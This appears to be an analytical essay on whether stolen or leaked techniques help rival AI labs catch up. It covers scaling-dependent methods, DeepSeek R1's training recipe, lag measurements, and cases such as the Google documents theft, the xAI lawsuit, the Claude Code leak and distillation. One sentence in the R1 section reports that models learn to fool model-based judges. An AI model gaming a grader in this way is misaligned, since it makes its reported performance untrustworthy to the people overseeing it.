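This correction is rough and incomplete. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on training data. An earlier statistical estimate put progress over the same period at 22,000x, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Epoch AI thinks better data might account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, the experiments missed the main source of progress, which a thief could take by copying datasets.

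### Techniques that help small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that many techniques help at any scale, so models would keep improving even if nobody got more compute. They tested several of these techniques on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In their results, a figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

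| Technique | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory. It saves time, cutting one run from 484 minutes to 320, but performs almost as many operations. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify the calculation itself, mainly so a finished model can run faster or handle longer texts.

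The headline gain of 3.5x comes from the smaller model, and it roughly halves when the model is about twice as large. It is therefore odd to call these techniques independent of compute. These results suggest that f(C) falls as C rises, which would make the techniques most useful to a rival with few chips. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also stopped each run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training, so some of the gain may only be faster early learning.

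By contrast, multi-query and sparse attention went from harmful to roughly neutral. The real improvement may be larger than the table shows, because at the larger size sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 against 3.542). By the paper's definition, that should count as a gain above 1.

A small laboratory that tried either technique would have concluded that it didn't work. A thief could conclude the same about a stolen method. If it makes his model worse on the only cluster he has, he can't easily tell whether the method needs more compute, he made a mistake, or his informant was wrong.

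Sanderson and colleagues also estimated gains from other researchers' published results. The largest gains, 20x to 50x for the Transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts models, came from techniques they class as dependent on compute. Of the techniques they class as independent of compute, layer normalization and rotary encoding gave about 1.7x each, and FlashAttention about 1x. They therefore agree with Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest gains go to whoever has the most chips, and disagree mostly about how much the smaller gains can add up to.

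### DeepSeek-V3's training efficiency

Sanderson and colleagues' main example of progress without the best hardware is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model in 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800. Meta needed about eleven times as much, 30.84 million hours on the better H100, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for renting an H100, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $4 million to $8 million. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting a country's hardware can't completely stop it from getting close to the frontier.

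That seems right, but it doesn't follow that good techniques can replace compute. The most important technique in DeepSeek-V3 is probably its mixture-of-experts design, which becomes more valuable as training runs get larger. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law to such models and predicts that the best designs are more than seven times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^22 FLOP, and that the advantage grows above that. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek had fewer and worse chips than its American rivals, but it had ample compute to benefit from this technique. A company with a thousandth of its compute would have gained less from the same design.

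The comparison with Llama also overstates DeepSeek's advantage. Meta released its model five months earlier and chose a design that uses every parameter for every token, so part of the elevenfold difference reflects that choice rather than the limits of what American laboratories could do. Both totals also exclude experiments.

DeepSeek got most of its methods from the public literature. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 techniques that DeepSeek used in the model's main training run, five of which it had developed itself. The share of outside ideas may be higher, since companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek got remarkably far with published ideas, though this doesn't rule out stolen help.

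### One stolen rule and two rivals

The Chinchilla rule is a good test case because, according to Shlegeris, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before Google DeepMind published it. Suppose someone had leaked it before publication to two rivals who were both following Kaplan's rule, one with enough compute for a training run of 10^21 FLOP and the other with enough for 10^24 FLOP.

Each gain can be calculated from the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Under Kaplan's rule, a 10^24 FLOP training run would use a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens of text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 830 billion tokens reaches the same loss.

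| | Compute-poor rival | Compute-rich rival |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute for the same loss after the leak | 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Gain | 1.9x | 18x |

Both rivals heard the same sentence and understood it equally well, but the poor one only roughly halves the compute it needs, while the rich one can match its old result with about an eighteenth of the compute or spend its whole budget on a much better model. The leak therefore leaves the poor rival further behind. The 18-fold saving is probably an upper limit, since it isn't clear how closely developers followed Kaplan's rule in large runs, and some may have noticed that their models needed more text.

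Not every technique favors labs with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which claims that filtering low-quality text out of the training data helps in small runs but hurts in sufficiently large ones. If so, a stolen filter might be more useful to a rival with less compute.

There is little evidence on reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's gain at different amounts of compute, but Forethought says nobody has done the same for reasoning training. Forethought suspects that this training depends on scale, because a model learns by having its successes rewarded and a weak model rarely succeeds. If so, reasoning training, the best-known secret of recent years, was most useful to companies that already had strong models.

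### What a technique costs to find

Thieves also avoid paying to find a technique, which can cost far more than using it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, and 12.3% at Zhipu AI, which spent $216 million.

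A thief who knew exactly what to do could therefore copy OpenAI's results for, at best, a tenth of the price. The saving could be smaller, because the other 90% includes producing synthetic training data, which he might still need, and basic research that led to nothing OpenAI has released. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain because, according to Epoch AI, it comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and depends on a guess about how OpenAI spreads research costs over several years.

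If followers save money by learning what works from the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Zhipu AI's share is barely larger, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Absolute spending may be a better comparison. Outside their final runs, MiniMax spent about $110 million and Zhipu AI about $190 million, compared with roughly $4.5 billion at OpenAI. Both companies developed their models with a small fraction of OpenAI's spending on experiments, though perhaps partly because those models were less capable.

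Barnett took 36 published techniques that Meta or DeepSeek used in their models and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The costs below are rough conversions from compute, based on Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and how fully developers use their chips.

| Technique | Published experiments | Cost to repeat today |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | $50 to $225 |
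| Chinchilla rule (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | $130,000 to $590,000 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design (2024) | 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 to $670,000 |
| All 36 techniques | About 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 million to $8 million |

Repeating the experiments in the Transformer paper would now cost less than a cheap laptop. All the experiments in the catalogue, which covers about a decade of work, took less than half the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final run. About half the techniques could have been developed on eight H100 chips. Nine used almost no compute because they only rearrange a calculation whose result is already known, though some needed a large cluster for a short time.

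Most of what a thief would save lies in the gap between these few million dollars and the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in one year. Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out the failures, much of the testing at larger scale, and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. A successful experiment is cheap once somebody has spent the money to find out which one to run.

Knowing what failed can therefore be worth as much as knowing the technique itself. An informant can pass on some of this knowledge quickly, for example by saying that a fashionable method stopped helping above a certain size. But a laboratory's full record of failures is too long for anyone to remember, so a thief would need the files. Even then, the record would be reliable only for work at a similar scale. Sparse attention, for example, failed at 50 million parameters but was harmless at 110 million.

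In the Chinchilla example, the published research behind the rule took about 100 times the compute of the poor rival's largest training run, and the gain at that rival's scale was small enough to overlook. The poor rival could not have found the rule itself, but it gets only 1.9x from having it. The rich rival gains far more from the leak. But it could have done the same research with about a tenth of the compute of one training run, so it needed the leak far less, unless it would have taken a long time to think of the experiment.

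It is unclear whether rediscovery is getting harder. The compute used to develop published techniques has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that developing a typical one will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. That would put most discoveries out of reach of universities and small companies, so fewer outsiders could publish what a laboratory was trying to hide. But researchers may be using more compute mainly because they have more.

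As compute grows, the richest labs can probably keep algorithmic secrets from each other for less time. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a margin that researchers would find hard to miss. A technique whose gain increases with scale becomes easier to notice as training runs grow, at least for companies that can afford those runs. So the rivals who could make the most use of such a secret are also the most likely to discover it themselves, though stealing it could still save them months.

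## How quickly rivals have caught up

Reasoning models are the best test so far of Aschenbrenner's prediction about secret breakthroughs. OpenAI announced the first of them, o1, on September 12, 2024, without publishing its method. A little over four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

That is far less than the two years Aschenbrenner's arithmetic requires for secrets to be worth 10x in compute. But the dates alone don't show how DeepSeek caught up, or how fully.

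### What outsiders knew about o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that the model had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, and that it did better with more training and more time to think. OpenAI showed users only summaries of these chains of thought, partly for "competitive advantage". Rivals therefore knew the general method but couldn't easily train a model on o1's own reasoning.

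Researchers had some warning even before that. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point to one of OpenAI's papers and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown as signs that the company was working on reasoning. By mid-2024, they write, every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute to answer a question.

Outsiders' guesses about the details were only partly right. Days after OpenAI announced o1, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* described a model that was trained on long reasoning chains with a great deal of reinforcement learning and that searched through possible answers as it responded. DeepSeek later got similar results without such a search. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), which reported just under four weeks of work on copying o1, claimed to have decoded the most important part, a way of learning from examples.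 Its 327 examples improved a model's mathematics, but the core of DeepSeek's method used no examples of reasoning.

Tülu 3, a family of open models, probably came closest. Its developers published their methods in November 2024, two months before R1. In *Thoughts on reasoning*, a set of slides on how OpenAI fine-tunes models with reinforcement learning, Lambert describes Tülu 3's techniques as very similar to OpenAI's.

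### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method in enough detail for others to try it. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, and repeated four steps 10,400 times:

1. Give the model 32 questions with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, and have it write 16 answers to each.
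2. Score each answer by fixed rules, with one reward for a correct result and another for following the required format.
3. Compare each answer's score with the average for the same question.
4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce answers like the better ones.

The comparison in step 3 uses a simple formula. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

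Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

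Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's base model on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, often mixed English and Chinese in reasoning that was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, further training on examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. An intermediate version fell to 59.0% on AIME, and the finished model scored 79.8%.

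An informant could explain the four steps in a few minutes, but Guo and colleagues also mention details that people usually learn by trying. One setting limits how far the model can change in each training update. Setting it too low reduces learning, and setting it too high may make training unstable. They also avoided using a second model to judge reasoning answers, because they had found that models learn to fool such judges. A rival who heard only the four steps would have had to work out these details, but doing so evidently did not take DeepSeek years.

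### What R1 matched

OpenAI published scores for the full o1 in September 2024 but at first released only o1-preview, a weaker early version. R1 did better than both in mathematics and competitive programming and slightly worse in science.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
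| Codeforces rating, programming contests | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

Each company tested its own model, so small differences mean little. R1 also had weaknesses that these tests don't measure. Guo and colleagues say it couldn't use tools such as search engines and was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did not really catch up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

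Cloutier and colleagues combined several tests into one score, on which R1 trailed o1 by 12.1 points. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview was released. DeepSeek therefore took about four months to match o1 on problems with checkable answers and perhaps twice as long to match it more broadly.

Both figures start from the day of OpenAI's announcement. By then OpenAI had kept its work quiet for about ten months, during which rivals didn't know there was anything to copy. It may therefore have had the method to itself for about 14 months before DeepSeek published, a lead equal to about 3.8x in compute at Aschenbrenner's basic rate.

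OpenAI seems to have revealed much of its secret by releasing the product. Epoch AI gives a similar example from biology, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

A leak could also explain how quickly DeepSeek caught up. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, which would have left DeepSeek little more than a month to work out the method. But DeepSeek added the reasoning training to a base model it was already building, and it may have started work on reasoning before September.

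### Lags across the industry

One model can be a fluke, so several groups have measured how far followers are behind in general. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The index assumes that a model's result on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a number s for how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. In its usual form, a model of this kind is

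expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fits the capabilities and difficulties to all the results at once, so it can compare models that took different tests.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. Its newer figures show an average gap of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch's index. A separate Epoch comparison found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The leading open models are now mostly Chinese, but the seven-month average includes earlier years when China was further behind.

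The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was four months behind on short tasks that test one skill. It was almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model must plan and complete a long attack. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns that neither figure predicts how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

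Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results closer to AISI's upper figure. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October 2026. In September, open models were about seven months behind on questions about photographs of half-assembled furniture, a task few developers are likely to train for.

Among the leading American companies, the gaps are much shorter. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, first place passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February and to OpenAI again in March. Some of these changes may not be real, because the lead was often about a point and the margins of error span ten points or more. But if one of these companies has a secret, it hasn't kept that company clearly ahead for even half a year.

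### Two ways to measure a lag

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A country worried about its lead may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which can be much longer.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) measured in two ways how far Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, trailed the US frontier. K3's preliminary ECI score of about 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, counting from when US models reached that score. But scaling01 also estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, would score 161, and projected that Moonshot would not reach that level until December, more than eight months after Anthropic.

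Epoch AI's own average has the same ambiguity. Epoch says the 8-point gap is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open model that matches the frontier of four months ago may therefore need twice that long to reach the current one.

The choice of test matters as much. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives heavy weight to coding and to models acting as agents, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Cloutier and colleagues rank Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined score but still prefer Fable for their daily work.

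Cloutier and colleagues also argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They divide the history into only three eras, with different tests, so the trend is based on very few cases. In the latest era, one open model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and another matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six. Only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of the 8.5 months that DeepSeek took to match o1.

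### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, with a few secret breakthroughs leaving everyone else stuck. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but the lead has been much shorter than he expected. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, which is worth about 2x in compute at his basic rate of progress. The four-month lag of open models is worth about 1.5x, while he had in mind a gap of 10x to 100x. The breakthrough he predicted did arrive, but it did not hold Chinese companies back for long.

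His forecast for laboratories that lock down remains untested, because none has locked down in the way he wanted. Released models may also understate the lead. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and that people would stop talking about China catching up once they were released. Both came out in September, too late to be included in most of the lags above. Even so, the longest estimates of how long rivals will take to match Mythos Preview are a little over a year. Nothing that outsiders have tested shows a lead of several years.

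### Why short lags don't settle the matter

Rivals could have stayed only a few months behind because secrets leaked, because they made the same discoveries themselves, because they distilled the leaders' models, or because the secrets never mattered much.

If compute and efficiency each grow about threefold a year, a leading laboratory's effective compute grows about ninefold. A rival with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute should be about a year behind. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, yet Chinese companies have usually been less than a year behind. These companies' methods can't be much worse than the leaders', unless distillation is making up the difference.

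The speed of catch-up is a problem for the know-how view too, since gaps between factories last for years. But followers only have to match what others have already done. Finding the next advance may take rarer skills. That would explain why Chinese companies keep getting close without ever taking the lead, though a shortage of chips might also explain it.

Better evidence would look at how particular rivals caught up:

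| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Leaked secrets | Rivals with informants or former employees of the leader catch up sooner, and their code repeats arbitrary choices from the leader's |
| Independent discovery | Dated records show a rival already testing the method, with its own false starts |
| Distillation | Rivals take longer to match models they can't use, and their own models repeat the leader's odd mistakes |
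| Unimportant secrets | Rivals' positions hardly change when a company publishes its method |

Some of this evidence exists for reasoning models. The secret was clearly important, given how much the training improved R1-Zero. Other laboratories' trials of DeepSeek's recipe suggested that distillation was probably not essential, although Guo and colleagues found many answers from OpenAI's models on the web pages they had used to train the base model. Independent discovery fits the evidence best, since several teams were working along similar lines and some of them guessed wrong. But a leak is hard to exclude. A single remark from someone at OpenAI that simple rewards were enough and no search was needed could have saved DeepSeek months, and only DeepSeek's internal records, not its paper, could reveal this.

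Mythos Preview might have been a good test of whether Chinese companies catch up by distillation, because Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to it. If those companies matched it as quickly as they matched earlier models, they could hardly have done so by copying its outputs. But in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos. Rivals can now learn from Fable 5, which makes the test much less reliable.

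### Meta's second attempt

Chinese companies have had skilled engineers but too few chips. Meta had the opposite problem in 2025, when its Llama 4 models disappointed despite ample compute. Cloutier and colleagues say that Llama 4 Maverick ended the excitement about open models that R1 had started. According to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favor of a closed one. Meta then spent heavily to hire researchers from its rivals for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and released a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

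Llama 4 is good evidence that compute isn't enough, but Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, suggests that a company with enough compute can buy much of what it lacks. Muse Spark scores 155.1 in Epoch AI's index, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI first passed on February 5, so Meta was about two months behind. The margin of error is wide, though, and at the bottom of its range Muse Spark would have been nearly five months behind. The best model when Muse Spark was released, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, and two weeks later GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

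It isn't clear what the new staff brought. They may have known specific techniques that Meta lacked, in which case Meta legally acquired what a spy would have stolen. Or they may have been better at choosing experiments and running large projects, or had enough authority to change how Meta worked, as Toyota's managers did at the Fremont plant. Techniques would be the more likely explanation if Meta's experimental models improved within weeks of a few people arriving, and know-how if they improved only after whole teams were in place. Meta hasn't published anything that would settle which it was. The year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark was long enough for either, and Meta could also use everything others published in that time, including DeepSeek's recipe.

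Comparing Meta with Moonshot gives a rough idea of what this spending achieved. If scaling01's preliminary score is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the level of Meta's Muse Spark in July 2026, about three months after Meta, even though Moonshot had far less money for chips and staff. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, which may explain some of its progress. Meta might also have done much worse without its new researchers.

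## Thefts, leaks and copying at AI companies

Thefts and leaks are more direct evidence than how quickly rivals catch up, since speed alone doesn't show whether they stole a technique or worked it out themselves. This is true at least when somebody can say what got out and who received it. The table summarizes these details for five cases.

| Case | What got out | Kind of knowledge | What a taker still needed | Gain to a rival |
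|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | About 14,000 pages of documents | Chip designs and infrastructure | Chips, money and a team | None found |
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Details from employees' discussions | Possibly algorithmic secrets | Compute, code and people who could fill in the rest | None known |
| xAI staff who left for OpenAI, 2025 | Source code, according to xAI | Code, and what the staff remembered | Very little | None shown |
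| Claude Code, 2026 | The code of a product | Software and written instructions | An equally good model | None shown |
| Distillation, alleged in 2026 | Millions of a model's answers | Abilities, without the methods behind them | A strong model to train further | Likely, but of unknown size |

### The Google supercomputer documents

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its clusters of AI chips. In May 2022 he began uploading material from Google's internal website to a personal account. He eventually took more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China's coverage of his trial. Prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

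The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists stolen secrets about Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its systems built from graphics chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. It lists no training techniques. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes the theft as one of "key AI code" and suspects that much more has been stolen. He may be right, but this theft involved 14,000 pages, far more than anyone could pass on in a short conversation.

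Much of this material would have been hard to use outside Google. A company that wanted its own TPU would have had to finish a design, find a factory to make it and write software for it. The documents about graphics chips would have been easier to use, because a rival can buy similar chips from Nvidia. Google hoped that some of the chip blueprints would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Both companies design their own chips, so either could probably have done far more with the blueprints than Ding.

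Ding's search for a job in China is in some ways better evidence than the files. From 2021 to early 2022, a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience developing graphics chips. Another worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google builds so much of its infrastructure itself and integrates it so closely. These companies would have liked Google's know-how, but they doubted that one engineer could bring it.

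A Beijing startup called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In the spring of 2023, he and its chairman tried to raise $5 million to $8 million for software to manage large clusters. They met three well-known investment firms, none of which invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, agreed that there was demand but wanted a fuller explanation of the implementation before it could judge whether the plan would work. By then Ding had been uploading documents for almost a year. Either he was reluctant to show what he had, or he couldn't explain how to build the system even with the documents.

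He left Rongshu and in October 2023 founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, with two full-time employees and one part-time. The next month, at an investors' event in Beijing, he claimed on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips.

Ding had far too little money to build one. MiraclePlus, the startup incubator that ran the event, normally invests $300,000 in each company it admits. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, so renting 10,000 of them would cost $360,000 to $720,000 a day, and MiraclePlus's investment would have paid for less than one day. The sum he had sought with Rongshu would have lasted only one to three weeks. However, Ding told MiraclePlus's founder that a state-owned company in Shanghai would provide computing power and 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million)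 if MiraclePlus took part.

Prosecutors produced no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, though he did download them to his own computer in December 2023. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defense, thought it very implausible that anyone could use the 105 documents at issue to replicate even part of Google's system. The judge, Vince Chhabria, found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going. *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (MLex, 2026) reports that Ding's lawyers cited this finding when they asked for a light sentence.

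A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended to benefit a foreign government, as the charge requires. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the usual range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient for such a brazen theft.

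The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of having "engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft, which doesn't establish that the company got anything useful. Zhisuan developed a software platform meant to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but there is no sign that anyone trained a frontier model with it. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, although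 The Wire China reports that Ding signed an investment agreement with MiraclePlus in November 2023.

Ding's failure is only weak evidence that leads rest on know-how. With three employees and almost no chips, he would have failed even if the documents had explained everything. He listed Sugon, a state-owned Chinese supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer, and its engineers might have done much more with the same documents.

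### The OpenAI staff forum

A theft from OpenAI is closer to what Aschenbrenner fears, but much less is publicly known about it. In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

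After the intrusion, Aschenbrenner, who still worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote to its board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other countries from stealing its secrets.

A staff forum is likely to contain short, valuable ideas, along with complaints about failed experiments. But people writing to colleagues leave out what everyone in the company already knows, so an outsider may read about a change without knowing the system it applies to. An engineer at another frontier lab could fill in many of these gaps from working on a similar system.

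No rival is known to have received the material, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's belief about the hacker. Someone without a government's resources could apparently reach discussions of this kind, but the intrusion doesn't show whether a competitor could have used them.

### The employees who left xAI

Ding had files but almost nothing else a developer needs. OpenAI, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI accused of theft, already had the chips, the engineers and experience with very large training runs, so it could have put a good idea to use quickly.

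xAI sued in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information with them to OpenAI. The complaint concerned eight people. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She noted that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI persuaded anyone to steal, or that the former employees had used stolen secrets in their new jobs (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

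xAI's second attempt also failed. In June, Lin ruled that it had not shown that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, to disclose confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She dismissed the case permanently, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. xAI had also sued Li himself, and in September 2025 Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

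These rulings leave open whether anything leaked. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint asks whether its claims would amount to a violation of the law if they were true, not whether they are true. xAI could describe what its employees did before they left, but it could not easily learn what they told their new colleagues.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the court's June decision distinguished asking a new employee to talk about past work from encouraging theft. Aschenbrenner expects breakthroughs to leak through this kind of conversation. If an engineer describes a breakthrough to his new employer in his first week, his old employer will probably never find out, and if it does, it may have no case against the new one.

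It is unclear how much OpenAI could have gained. Mertens and colleagues' estimates of how efficiently the two companies use compute are too imprecise to show which had better methods. OpenAI would also have had to adapt xAI's code to its own systems. Knowing which of xAI's experiments had worked might have been more useful than the code, and an engineer could have passed that on without taking any files.

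### Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant and one of its main products. The leak, about half a million lines, let all its rivals look at the code. Anthropic blamed human error in preparing an update and said no customer data had been exposed. Copies spread online within hours, too quickly for the company to recall them.

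Claude Code is the software around a model. It gives the model instructions, lets it read files and run commands, and selects the information the model receives. The model runs on other computers, so the leak did not include its weights or the methods Anthropic used to train it.

If Claude Code's success came mainly from this software, competitors should have been able to match it within weeks. OpenAI and Google had already released the code of their own programming assistants, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which suggests they thought the model, not the software, was the part worth protecting.

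The leaked code probably contained some know-how. Engineers who build such a product learn by trial and error which instructions keep a model from making particular mistakes, and write them into the software. A rival can read these instructions, but they are fitted to Claude, and another company's model will make different mistakes.

Any benefit to rivals from the leaked code would be hard to detect. A company might keep its engineers away from it for legal reasons, and one that borrowed from it would have no reason to say so. Rival products also improve whenever their makers release a new model. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the same model in a rival's product with and without the borrowed ideas. This would measure only the value of the software, which may be a small part of Anthropic's lead.

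### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, does not require stealing files. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. The White House has since accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

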